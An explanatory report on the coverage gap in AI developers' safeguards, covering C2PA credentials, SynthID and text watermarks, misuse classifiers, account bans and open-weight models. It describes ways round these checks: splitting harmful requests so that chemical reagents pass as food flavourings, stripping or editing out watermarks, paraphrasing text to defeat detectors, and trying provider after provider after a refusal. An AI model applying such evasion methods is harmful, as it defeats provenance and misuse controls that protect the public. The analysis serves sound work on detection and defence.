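# The coverage gap when each AI developer polices only its own outputs and users

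## How AI developers police their own outputs and users, and where their reach ends

Companies that develop generative AI models mark the text, images, audio and video their models produce so that others can later identify them as AI-made. This is meant to limit deception, when people mistake AI-made material for a photograph or a person's own words. To limit misuse, such as fraud, hacking or propaganda, the companies screen requests, refuse some of them and close the accounts of users who break the rules.

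A provider, meaning any company that offers an AI model or AI product to users, can police AI outputs and users only within its own service. The coverage gap is the AI-made content and AI misuse that no developer's own safeguards can detect or stop, because it falls outside that developer's service. A platform is a service, such as a social network, where people share content, whoever made it. A picture on a platform may have come from any of many image generators. A person turned away by one chatbot can open another in the next browser tab.

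Providers' four main tools are signed metadata, watermarks, misuse classifiers and misuse monitoring. Each depends on the provider controlling one particular thing and stops working where that control ends.

### Marking the content

Signed metadata is a digitally signed record of a file's origin that travels with the file. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Content Credentials, the open format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). When an image generator finishes a picture, its software writes a manifest that states when the picture was made, with what tool, and whether AI was involved. The software adds a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the picture's data that changes if anyone alters the picture. Then it signs the whole record with a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone with suitable software can later recompute the hash, check the signature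 against the matching public key, and look up whether the signer is on a list of trusted ones. A successful check establishes who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. C2PA explicitly makes no judgement about whether the picture is true to life.

The provider loses control of the file as soon as the user downloads it. The provenance record is stored alongside the pixels, so deleting it doesn't change how the picture looks. The record can also be lost by accident. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads and downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the causes. Because the standard is opt-in, a generator may never write a record at all. C2PA itself answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials.

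A watermark cannot be deleted the way metadata can, because it is a hidden, machine-readable pattern in the content itself. The pattern is in the pixels of an image or in a text's choice among equally suitable words. It can survive a screenshot that destroys the metadata, though it holds much less information. Detecting it requires the secret key that determines the pattern, and a detector with the wrong key cannot tell a watermarked image from an unmarked one. For instance, Anthropic cannot use its key for the text of its model Claude to detect that a different AI wrote a passage, even if that passage has its own watermark.

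Companies can extend detection beyond their own outputs by agreeing on a common watermark. In June 2025, Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess warned in *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content* that Google's detector would not flag something made with ChatGPT. By October 2026, Google had opened a detector to the public that reads marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao services, with Apple to follow, as Simons (2026) reported in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*. This is an improvement for anyone checking a picture, but the detector still covers only the participating companies.

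### Screening and banning the users

A misuse classifier is a model that screens prompts or outputs for forbidden uses, such as making a chemical weapon. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage design. First, a probe, which is a test on the AI model's internal computations that takes little compute, screens all traffic. Suspicious-looking exchanges then go to a more powerful classifier. It examines the user's request and the model's answer together because attackers had learned to split a harmful exchange into two harmless-looking halves, for example by getting the model to refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings.

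Anthropic reports that this system adds about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real traffic. It also reports that testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts to break the system, over more than 1,700 hours. But the system works only if the provider runs the server. The probe reads the model's internal numbers, which exist only on the machine running the model, and the provider can block an answer only because it passes through the provider's computers on the way to the user. Even a perfect classifier would have no effect on a question typed into another provider's chatbot.

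In misuse monitoring, the provider reviews account activity over time to find and ban users who break its rules, whereas a classifier checks single exchanges. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year for malicious cyber activity. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The team summarised each account's activity and matched it to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The median account had used Claude for 16 of these techniques. Monitoring depends on logs because a request to tidy up a script may look innocent on its own but suspicious alongside the account's other activity.

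A developer's logs also limit what it can police. Guru and colleagues drew on activity in Anthropic's own chatbot, coding tool and programming interface, and Anthropic bans accounts "to cut off access to Claude", according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. It banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 and received 398,000 appeals, about a tenth of which succeeded. Its logs cannot show how many of those who stayed banned carried on with another company's model. Some users hold accounts at several companies from the start. OpenAI has found threat actors using different AI models at different points in their work, and in 2025 it confirmed that Anthropic had also flagged an actor it had disrupted.

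### Models that leave the building

All four tools depend on the provider keeping the model on its own machines. Some developers instead release open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download and run on their own hardware. People often call these models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that "open-weight" is the accurate term because most releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. They also stress that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can recall them afterwards.

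Once a user runs the model on their own hardware, the developer can't run a classifier on that use or review logs of it. Developers can ship filters along with the weights, and according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) these can be valuable, but a user with access to the model can trivially switch them off. The same paper counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically to disable safeguards. Tse and colleagues note that users can also run the model without any labelling software, and can remove a watermark built into the weights by training the model further or editing the weights directly.

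The largest open-weight models currently require substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. This limits misuse less than it might, because one such actor can retrain a model and share it with everyone else.

### Two gaps with different victims

These limits leave two gaps that are easily confused. First, a person checking content, such as a newspaper picture editor, may be unable to tell where it came from. Second, a user whom one provider has refused or banned can go elsewhere. Fixing one gap does little for the other. A single tool that could read every company's marks would help the picture editor a great deal, but it would not hinder the banned user. If every provider knew whom the others had banned, an editor with an unmarked file would still not know its source.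 Open-weight models widen both gaps.

The two examples below give a rough sense of the size of each. Their numbers are invented and only illustrate how the parts combine.

### What a clean result means

A detector gives a clean result when it finds no mark that it can read. Suppose that 70% of AI-made images carry a mark when they leave the generator, that 80% of those marks survive sharing, and that the checker's tool can read half of the surviving marks. The tool then flags 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.28, or 28%, of AI-made images. Suppose also that half of all images in circulation are AI-made and that the tool never flags a human-made one. For 1,000 images this gives:

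| | Flagged | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made | 140 | 360 | 500 |
| Human-made | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Of the 860 images with a clean result, 360 (42%) are AI-made. Before running the tool, the checker would have put the chance that an image was AI-made at 50%. A clean result therefore lowers that chance only slightly, whereas a flag in this example shows that the image is AI-made. In general, if a share *p* of images are AI-made and the tool flags a share *d* of those, the chance that a clean image is AI-made is *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*).

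A tool that could read every company's marks would flag 56% of AI-made images. The formula then gives a 31% chance that an image with a clean result is AI-made, down from 42%. If every generator also marked its images, that chance would fall to 17%, all of it due to marks lost in sharing. The chance also depends heavily on *p*, the share of images that are AI-made. If only one image in ten is AI-made, a clean result from the original tool leaves a 7% chance that the image is AI-made, but that chance is low almost entirely because AI images are rare.

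The guess of 70% may be too high. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) found machine-readable marks in the output of 19 out of 50 image systems, or 38%. That figure predates the companies' current marking programmes, and it is a share of systems, while the calculation uses a share of images. The share of images may well have been higher, because nearly all the companies in the sample that ran their own model in their own product did mark their output. Using 38% anyway raises the result from 42% to 46%.

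More importantly, the averages are too optimistic because they describe images picked at random, and the images people most want to check are seldom random. Somebody faking a photograph of a politician has good reason to choose a generator that leaves no mark, or to remove the mark afterwards. For such images *d* is close to zero, and a clean result carries almost no information.

OpenAI's *Content provenance*, its guide for developers who use its checking tool, tells them to treat the result "not_detected" as an absence of evidence, never as proof that a person made the file. The file may still be an OpenAI image that came from an older model or whose marks were damaged. The tool also does not look for other companies' output. If an image carries a valid Content Credential from another company, the outcome is still "not_detected", although a separate field may name the issuer. A developer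 who reads only the outcome would miss the credential.

### Trying one provider after another

Suppose a user takes a harmful request to five providers, and each stops the user with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The probability that all five stop the user is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, so the user gets through at one or more of them about 92% of the time.

This assumes that the user tries all five. The figure is 78% with three and 64% with two. In a survey in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4% of 170 active users of AI chatbots had used two or more, and the median was three. People looking for a way round a refusal presumably try harder than these ordinary users.

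The weakest assumption in this calculation is that providers' decisions are independent. Providers train similar classifiers on similar examples, so they tend to stop the same blatant requests and miss the same well-disguised ones. If half of all harmful requests are blatant and each provider stops them with probability 0.9, while the other half are subtle and each provider stops them with probability 0.3, the average is still 0.6, but the chance of getting through somewhere drops from 92% to 70%. If all five providers always made the same decision, it would be 40%. Providers could deliberately move closer to that case by warning one another about users they have caught. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) expresses the hope that other developers will recognise similar patterns on their own platforms. If the first provider to stop a user could get the other four to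 do the same, the user would have one real attempt instead of five, without any provider having to improve its classifier.

When defences are correlated because they share a weakness, fewer users get past at least one developer's defences, but those who do can get past all of them. Tse and colleagues raise a similar concern about open-weight models: a small number of base models underlie a large share of the applications that other companies build, so a single unresolved flaw can cause failures in many products at once.

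Providers also differ in strictness, which makes the average very misleading. If four providers stop the user with probability 0.9 and the fifth with probability 0.1, the average rises to 0.74, well above the original 0.6, yet the user still gets through 93% of the time. Almost all of that comes from the one lax provider. If that provider is replaced with a downloadable model whose safeguards the user has removed, the user gets through 100% of the time, however strict the other four become.

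Getting past a model's safeguards helps a user only if that model can do the task, though. If just two of the five models can, the 92% falls to 64%. A strict provider with the most capable model can therefore deny users a capability they can't get elsewhere, for as long as its lead lasts. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that open-weight models lag the leading closed ones by less than a year. The lead doesn't matter for tasks that older models already do well, such as writing a passable phishing email. It may matter a good deal for realistic video. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) traces how a small number of image models capable of realistic sexual deepfakes drove the pattern of abuse, and concludes that the choices of a few video developers and distributors could do the same.

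## SynthID, a watermark for images and audio that several companies share

Several competing AI companies now mark images or audio with SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. Because they share the watermark, a picture editor can detect AI-generated images from more companies with a single check.

### How the mark gets into a file and out again

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for images, which consists of two neural networks. An encoder adds the watermark to a finished picture by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. A decoder takes any picture and returns a score, which is high if the watermark seems to be there.

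Google DeepMind trains the two networks together. The encoder marks a picture, software then edits it at random, for example by cropping or compressing it, and the decoder has to tell the result apart from edited pictures without a mark. Write *f* for the encoder, *g* for the decoder, *x* for a picture and *τ* for a random edit. The training looks for the *f* and *g* that minimise the average of

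ℓ(*g*(*τ*(*f*(*x*))), marked) + ℓ(*g*(*τ*(*x*)), unmarked), subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ *ε*.

Here ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, *d* measures how different two pictures look, and *ε* is the largest difference the designers will accept. The left-hand penalty is for missed marks and the right-hand penalty is for false alarms. Because the decoder receives only edited pictures, the encoder has to learn marks that stay readable after ordinary editing. A larger *ε* would make the mark sturdier but easier to see.

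SynthID's encoder needs no information about the model that made the image. Other methods add the watermark during generation, which can avoid any loss of quality but ties the watermark to one model. Google has many image models and keeps replacing them, so with those methods it would have needed more and more detectors. SynthID avoids this by adding the watermark after the image is made. This also makes it easy to share, since a partner can mark its images without rebuilding its own model.

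A shared watermark also has to show which company's output it marks. SynthID can carry a payload, a string of bits that the decoder reads separately from detecting the mark. Different partners can have different payloads. SynthID-O, the variant for outside partners, holds 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel image.

SynthID marks the pixels of every video frame, according to Google DeepMind (2024). In audio, it alters the sound's frequency components, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. Some output, such as very simple pictures and very small edits, may carry no readable mark from the start, according to *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page for Google's Gemini app.

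### How a Google watermark became a shared one

SynthID began on 29 August 2023 as a trial for some cloud customers using Google's image generator Imagen, according to the trade news site PPC Land. In early 2025, the chipmaker NVIDIA became the first outside partner when it agreed to mark videos from its Cosmos model. *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) announced a web portal for checking files on 20 May 2025. At first the portal checked for Google's own marks, and only journalists, media professionals and researchers could join the waiting list.

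OpenAI adopted SynthID a year later. On 19 May 2026 it began marking images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its programming interface, and on 31 July it added some of its audio. Other adopters by then included Kakao, a South Korean internet company, and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026), dated 24 July, also named Apple as a partner.

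Google opened the portal to everyone on 7 October 2026, the date of Kohli's *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists OpenAI, NVIDIA, Kakao and "soon" Apple as partners whose watermarks the portal reads. It does not list ElevenLabs, so a company can apparently adopt the watermark without people being able to check its output there.

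A company on the list also may not mark everything it makes. OpenAI's announcements cover images and audio but not video, and the images it generated before May 2026 have no SynthID mark. NVIDIA's original agreement covered videos from one hosted preview of Cosmos.

The portal reports either "watermark detected" or "watermark not detected", and for video and audio it also shows which segments carry the mark. Constantin (2026) points out in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* that a positive result does not show whether AI made the whole file or only edited it. A real news photograph with an AI-edited sky could therefore get the same result as an entirely AI-generated image.

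### Why 180 billion marked items is not a share

Constantin reports that Google had marked more than 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio by the October launch. The total for images and videos was about 100 billion on 19 May, so it grew by roughly 570 million a day.

The 180 billion figure does not measure the share of AI-made content that carries the mark. Calculating that share would also require knowing how much content every other generator had produced, including models that people run on their own computers. If the world had made 200 billion AI images and videos since 2023, 180 billion would be 90% of them, but it would be 18% if the total were a trillion.

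It is also unclear whether Google has counted consistently. In May 2025 Kohli put the total at over 10 billion "pieces of content". That October, Gowal and colleagues put it at over ten billion "images and video frames". If each frame counts separately, an eight-second clip at 24 frames per second adds 192 to the total.

The proportion of all AI images that carry the watermark would also not measure the proportion among images in circulation, because many marked images are never shared.

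People check few of the marked items. Google's tools in Search, Chrome and the Gemini app handle more than a million requests a day, or about one for every 570 newly marked items. SynthID will affect what most people see only if platforms run the decoder automatically. Gowal and colleagues expect this, and think decoders will eventually check most of the content people share on the web.

### How reliably the decoder finds the mark

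Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O against seven other watermarks on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. They applied 30 kinds of ordinary edits, such as filters, compression and added text, and set each detector to a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The figures below give the percentage of marked images that each detector found.

| | SynthID-O | Best of the other seven |
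|---|---|---|
| No editing | 100% | 100% |
| Edits of random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| Edits at their most severe | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Several severe edits combined | 98.06% | 55.96% |

WAM, an open-source watermark from Meta, came second in every row with editing. Human raters also noticed fewer flaws in SynthID-O's images than in those of any other watermark, although more robust watermarks usually make images look worse.

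These results are strong for everyday editing, but Google ran the test itself, on the partner variant. Rijo found no accuracy rates in the public portal's documents. The table also omits deliberate attempts to defeat the watermark. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive.

Reading the payload is harder than detecting the mark. Under the most severe edits, SynthID-O's decoder got 98.07% of individual bits right, or an average of two or three wrong bits in a 136-bit payload, but the test used no error correction. Six bits can distinguish 64 companies, so a 136-bit payload could repeat the company's identity many times.

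A false alarm rate of 0.1% can still matter if few of the images people check are marked. Suppose a newspaper checks 100,000 images, 1,000 of which carry the mark. The decoder would flag nearly all of those and about 99 of the 99,000 unmarked images, so roughly one flag in eleven would be wrong. Google describes false alarms on its portal as very rare, but without a published rate, an editor cannot do this calculation for the portal.

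The watermark has also worked outside the laboratory. In summer 2026, a hoax image of US senator Mitch McConnell circulated while he was largely out of public view after a hospital stay. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the watermark was still readable after people had screenshotted the image and shared it across several platforms. The image had serious potential to mislead, but the watermark could expose it only because its maker had used a generator that marks its output.

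### The checks that stayed separate

Companies that share a watermark do not necessarily share a detector. OpenAI released its own verification tool when it adopted SynthID in May 2026. The tool now also covers audio and PDFs, but OpenAI still limits it to signals from its own products. Google's Gemini app likewise recognises SynthID only in Google's output.

Gemini's SynthID check can therefore fail to detect a ChatGPT picture's SynthID mark even when the mark is readable. Gemini may still identify the picture from its Content Credentials, if they are still in the file. Google tells Gemini users that a missing mark means Google's AI did not create or edit the picture. That claim is too strong, because Google acknowledges on the same help page that the mark may become undetectable after many alterations.

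Meta chose a different watermark, Content Seal, which it introduced in July 2026 along with its image generator Muse Image. It also previewed a detector for the watermark. Reuters generated 40 images with Muse Image, and the detector recognised all of them. When Reuters cropped the images to between about a third and a half of their size, the detector missed 55%, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI detector can't catch its own cropped fakes*. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal.

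The 55% does not show how much better SynthID is, because Reuters used 40 images and one harsh kind of edit, while Google's team averaged over 30 kinds, most of them unrelated to cropping. A fair comparison would test both companies' current watermarks on the same crops. Still, Reuters showed that Meta's detector often failed to identify cropped images, which Meta had advertised it could do.

The EBU (2026), an association of public broadcasters, surveyed the detectors that technology companies had released by the end of that summer. The following account of the tools that look for marks draws on that survey and on Google's October launch.

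| Detector | Whose marks it reads | Files it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector | Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA, Kakao | Images, video, audio |
| Gemini app | SynthID from Google; Content Credentials from many companies | Images, video, audio |
| OpenAI's verification tool | OpenAI | Images, audio, PDFs |
| Meta's detector | Meta | Images, video, audio |
| TikTok's detector | TikTok, CapCut and other ByteDance tools | Images, video |

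An editor with a picture of unknown origin must therefore check at least three sites, run by Google, Meta and TikTok. NVIDIA also offers broadcasters a classifier that looks for statistical traces of AI generation in video and needs no watermark. The EBU had mixed results with the demonstration version.

### One dominant mark or several

Gowal and colleagues argue that watermarking can help against misinformation only if companies mark all AI content with one scheme, or as few as possible. Each extra scheme requires another detector, which is a nuisance for an editor checking one file and a substantial cost for a platform that checks every upload. Each detector also adds false alarms. If five detectors each wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images, and their errors are independent, together they would wrongly flag about 0.5%.

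A company that joins an existing scheme also doesn't have to develop its own robust watermark. The Verge's *Meta made its own AI detection system* argues that Meta should have used Google's SynthID, because Meta's system, Content Seal, sounds less accessible and less reliable.

However, every company that adopts SynthID depends on a competitor, because Google runs the portal and sets the terms for using it. Users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, and a Google representative confirmed to Simons that there is no other way to sign in. OpenAI is less dependent on Google because it has its own detector and also attaches Content Credentials, an open format. But a smaller partner without a detector could do little if Google changed the terms.

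Open-source watermarks would remove much of this dependence. Meta offers a set of them, called Meta Seal, that can mark any model's output. Google has open-sourced SynthID's text version but keeps the image version proprietary. Gowal and colleagues warn that watermarks become particularly easy to defeat once attackers have the encoder or decoder. That is a good reason to keep the decoder secret, but a much weaker reason to leave it with Google, because a body that the participating companies governed jointly could also keep it secret.

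A dominant watermark is also a single point of failure. Anyone who learned to defeat SynthID could do so for all the partners at once, and anyone who learned to forge it could get a genuine photograph flagged as AI-made. Google can update the decoder against a new attack, but it cannot change the marks in images already in circulation.

Using several watermarks would limit how much failed at once, but it would not give any individual picture a backup. If SynthID failed, Meta's Content Seal would not help identify a picture from Gemini, because the picture doesn't carry that mark. The backup has to be another signal for the same picture, such as Content Credentials or a fingerprint. A fingerprint is a compact numerical description that the provider stores when it generates an image, so it can check for a match later. Gowal and colleagues suggest requiring both a correct payload and a matching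 fingerprint, so that a forged mark alone would not be enough.

The limits on bulk queries are harder to defend. The portal has a daily limit and its terms ban automated bulk checking, while Gemini allows about ten images, ten videos and ten audio files a day. Gowal and colleagues list query limits among the ways to protect a watermark, because attackers can learn from repeated access to the detector. An editor will rarely notice these limits, but they prevent a researcher from using the portal to estimate what share of a platform's content is AI-made, a figure that Google's count leaves out and that would take thousands of checks.

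Google has a separate service for businesses, the Content Detection API, for tasks such as sorting feeds and catching insurance fraud. It covers images from Google and from other popular models. According to InfoQ (2026), it analyses artefacts and noise patterns in the pixels, which makes it at least partly an AI-content classifier. It can therefore catch unmarked images, but Gowal and colleagues consider such tools generally less reliable than watermarks. OpenAI's verification API looks for actual marks, but only OpenAI's.

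Google could instead give vetted organisations bulk access to the full cross-company check. It has made selective arrangements before. In 2025, well before the portal opened to the public, Kohli announced a partnership with the verification company GetReal Security so that others besides Google could detect SynthID.

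## Text watermarks that each company reads with its own key

Google, OpenAI and several other companies share a watermark for images but not for text. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each mark text with their own key, and OpenAI's method also differs from the other two. A teacher checking whether a chatbot wrote an essay therefore has no single detector that can find all three marks.

### How SynthID-Text marks a text

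A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID-Text, Google's watermark for text, makes this pick depend on a secret key. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) announced the method in May 2024, and the company released the code that October, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024).

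*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes how software adds the watermark. The software first draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities. After "The weather today was cold and" (Anthropic's example), the candidates might be "overcast" and "grey". A formula then computes each candidate's score from the key, the few preceding tokens and the candidate itself. The candidates compete in a knockout tournament in which the higher score wins each match, and the overall winner becomes the next token. Adding rounds makes the watermark stronger.

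Because the scores depend on the preceding tokens, "grey" may score higher in one sentence and "overcast" in the next. To anyone without the key, the choices look as random as in unmarked text. A detector with the key can recompute the scores of all the tokens in a finished text and average them. People choose their words without knowing the scores, so the average for their writing stays close to chance, while marked text averages higher.

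SynthID-Text has a mode that preserves the model's own probabilities when averaged over all possible scores. Nature Asia reports that Google found no loss of quality in this mode across about 20 million Gemini responses. Nemecek and colleagues tested the same mode on two open-weight models with 500 prompts and found that the watermark affected the prose no more than a new random seed did.

### A worked example

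Suppose that every token has a score of either 0 or 1, with equal chances, and that each tournament has just two candidates. If the candidates are different words, the winner scores 1 unless both candidates score 0, so its chance of scoring 1 is 3/4. If the software happens to draw the same word twice, there is nothing to choose between and the chance stays at 1/2. Write *c* for the share of steps at which both draws give the same word. The average score of marked text is then

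0.5*c* + 0.75(1 − *c*) = 0.75 − 0.25*c*.

With *c* = 0.6, marked text averages 0.60, while unmarked text averages 0.50.

An unmarked passage can also average more than 0.50 by luck. The standard error, which measures the typical size of such deviations, is 0.5/√*n* for a text of *n* tokens. At 200 tokens it is 0.035, so an average of 0.60 is 2.8 standard errors above the 0.50 expected by chance. At 800 tokens the same average is 5.7 standard errors above, because quadrupling the length halves the standard error.

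A detector that flags any text that scores more than 2.33 standard errors above chance will wrongly flag 1% of unmarked passages. In this example, it would catch about 70% of marked passages at 200 tokens and nearly all of them at 800.

Now suppose another company runs its own detector on the same text. Its key produces different scores, which had no influence on the tournaments. Each word is therefore as likely to score 0 as 1, and the average falls back to 0.50. A longer text doesn't help, because there is no signal to accumulate.

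| Length of text | Average with the right key | Standard errors above chance | Average with another company's key | Standard errors above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 0.60 | 2.8 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 800 tokens | 0.60 | 5.7 | 0.50 | 0 |

Real detection can be weaker than in the example. With the false alarm rate set to 1%, Nemecek and colleagues detected 39% of watermarked passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. They used Google's open code and a plain average of the scores, though the code also includes a trained detector. Google and Anthropic keep the settings they use in their products secret, so their detectors may do better or worse.

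### Three companies, three keys

Google has marked text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI followed in 2026, when an EU duty to mark AI-generated text took effect. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* and OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describe the companies' approaches. Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026) gives more details of OpenAI's plan.

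| Company | Method | Text that carries the mark | Who can run the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini's consumer products | No public detector |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations, such as regulators, media and researchers, on request |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible EU users; elsewhere only if a customer of the programming interface turns it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

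Anthropic has the broadest coverage of the three. It lists 19 Claude models that support the mark, including when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. The mark may be unreliable on some older models if a developer changes the settings that control the randomness of word choice. OpenAI decided against marking ChatGPT's text worldwide at launch, so an essay that a student in Chicago writes with ChatGPT may carry no mark for even OpenAI's own detector to find.

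Anthropic's detector would need at least Google's key to detect a watermark in Gemini's text, and both OpenAI's key and its scoring method to detect one in ChatGPT's.

樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an interview in a Chinese science newspaper, gives an example of that method from Li Xiang, the first author of OpenAI's technical report. Suppose a model would continue "Today's weather is very" with "warm" or "cold", each half the time. Half of all possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over the keys, the two words remain equally likely, but any one key makes one of them detectably more likely. With some earlier watermarks, the key and the preceding words completely determined the next word, so the same prompt could keep producing the same answer. textGrain limits how much of the model's randomness the watermark may use up.

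This extra freedom can make the mark harder to find. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) compare textGrain with Gumbel-max, an older method in which the key determines each word. They consider a text of *n* tokens where a share of about *n*^(−*p*) still carries the mark after editing, and where the chance of a word other than the most likely one is about *n*^(−*q*). As *n* grows, a detector can find a Gumbel-max mark if 2*p* + *q* < 1, but can find a basic version of textGrain only if *p* + *q* < 1/2. If *q* = 0.2, *p* must be below 0.4 for Gumbel-max and below 0.3 for textGrain, so more of the textGrain mark has to survive editing. The result applies to very long texts and doesn't give a detection rate for an ordinary essay.

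In OpenAI's own tests, textGrain matched or beat the other methods the company tried, including SynthID-Text, although Rijo notes that OpenAI published no figures for the comparison. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by the French AI company Mistral on 2 December 2026, presents another text watermark and reports that it beats both SynthID-Text and textGrain. Mistral's method picks one of several hidden sets of keys for each request, and Mistral tested it with up to 64 sets. If each developer keeps choosing the method that does best in its own tests, a common detector will have to handle more and more methods.

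### Running every detector in turn

Someone with access to all the detectors could simply try them one after another. As with images, though, each extra detector adds false alarms. Suppose there are ten detectors and each wrongly flags 1% of human-written texts. Since the companies choose their keys separately, it is reasonable to treat the errors as independent. The chance that at least one detector flags a human text is

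1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096, or 9.6%.

Among 1,000 essays that students wrote themselves, about 96 would be flagged at least once.

The checker could bring the total back down to about 1% by setting each detector to a false alarm rate of 0.1%, but the detectors would then miss more watermarks. In the worked example, the stricter threshold lowers the share of watermarked 200-token passages detected from about 70% to about 40%, and passages would need about 320 tokens to get back to 70%. Google's image watermark can use such a strict threshold because an image holds a much stronger signal than a paragraph.

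### Why short, factual and rewritten text carries little signal

The watermark can act only where the model has a real choice of next word. Anthropic's example is a sentence that names Isaac Newton's most famous work, where "Principia" has to be followed by "Mathematica". In the worked example, this corresponds to drawing the same word twice. If that happens at 96% of steps instead of 60%, marked text scores only 0.51 on average. The detector would then need 20,000 tokens (about 15,000 words) instead of 200 to reach the same 2.8 standard errors.

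Computer code is especially hard to watermark. Nemecek and colleagues measured how well detection scores separated watermarked from unmarked output, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the two models tested, the results were 0.78 and 0.82 for prose but only 0.55 and 0.57 for code. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. The samples were also short. Anthropic acknowledges that code generally carries less of a watermark, though its software can still mark comments, where the wording can vary freely.

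Detection is less reliable on short texts because the detector has fewer choices to average. In OpenAI's tests on psychology texts, with a 1% false alarm rate, the detector found about 80% of marked passages at 200 tokens and 95% at 400. The EU's code of practice calls for marks only on text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*. Many product reviews and social media posts are shorter than that.

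Rewriting weakens the watermark more than the number of changed words suggests, because each score also depends on the words before it. Suppose each score in the worked example depends on a token and the three before it. A score then survives only if all four tokens are unchanged. If an editor replaces 10% of tokens at random, 0.9⁴ = 66% of scores survive. If the editor replaces 25%, only 32% do. The table compares the resulting detection rates with textGrain's, which come from 樊's interview. Both are for texts of 400 tokens.

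| Words swapped | Detected in the worked example | Detected by OpenAI's detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 92% |
| 10% | 62% | 66% |
| 25% | 14% | 17% |

The close match is partly luck, since the example's numbers are invented and textGrain works differently. But it shows how a fairly light edit can defeat a detector that works well on unedited text.

A full rewrite by another model removes the watermark, and translation usually does too. If a user asks ChatGPT to rephrase a passage from Claude, Anthropic's detector will probably find nothing, while OpenAI's may find a new watermark. The text would then be traced only to ChatGPT, even though Claude first wrote it.

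A watermark can also label a person's own writing as AI output. If a person writes a press release and has Claude translate it, the whole translation carries the mark because Claude chooses every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warns that public relations teams could mark their own work this way. Proofreading is less likely to leave a mark because Claude changes few words.

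### Classifiers that need no key

An AI-content classifier avoids the problem of separate keys because it judges a text by its style. Pangram sells one that can check text from any developer without that developer's help, even if the text has no watermark. The newsletter platform Substack has built Pangram's tools into its service. Anthropic mentions the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and overuse of the word "quietly" as two habits of AI writing that such software can detect.

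One classifier also replaces many separate tests. If it wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, it would flag 10 of the 1,000 student essays, while the ten watermark detectors together would flag 96. Even with a false alarm rate of 9%, it would flag 90, slightly fewer than the detectors.

A classifier's false alarm rate is hard to know because it depends on how closely a person's writing resembles AI writing. A rate measured on newspaper articles may be wrong for school essays. Nemecek and colleagues cite 2023 research in which classifiers flagged non-native English writers more often, since a limited vocabulary makes text more predictable. A watermark detector's false alarm rate follows from its threshold, because unmarked text has no connection with the key. The detector doesn't assess style, so it has no such bias against non-native writers, although it may miss more marked text in some languages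 than in others.

OpenAI withdrew its text classifier in 2023 because of its low accuracy, according to Information Age. Both classifiers and models have changed since, so that failure is a poor guide to how well commercial classifiers work now. But even with better training, classifiers may remain vulnerable to changes in writing style. Users can ask a model to write in a different style or paraphrase its output, and developers can change how a model writes by releasing a new version.

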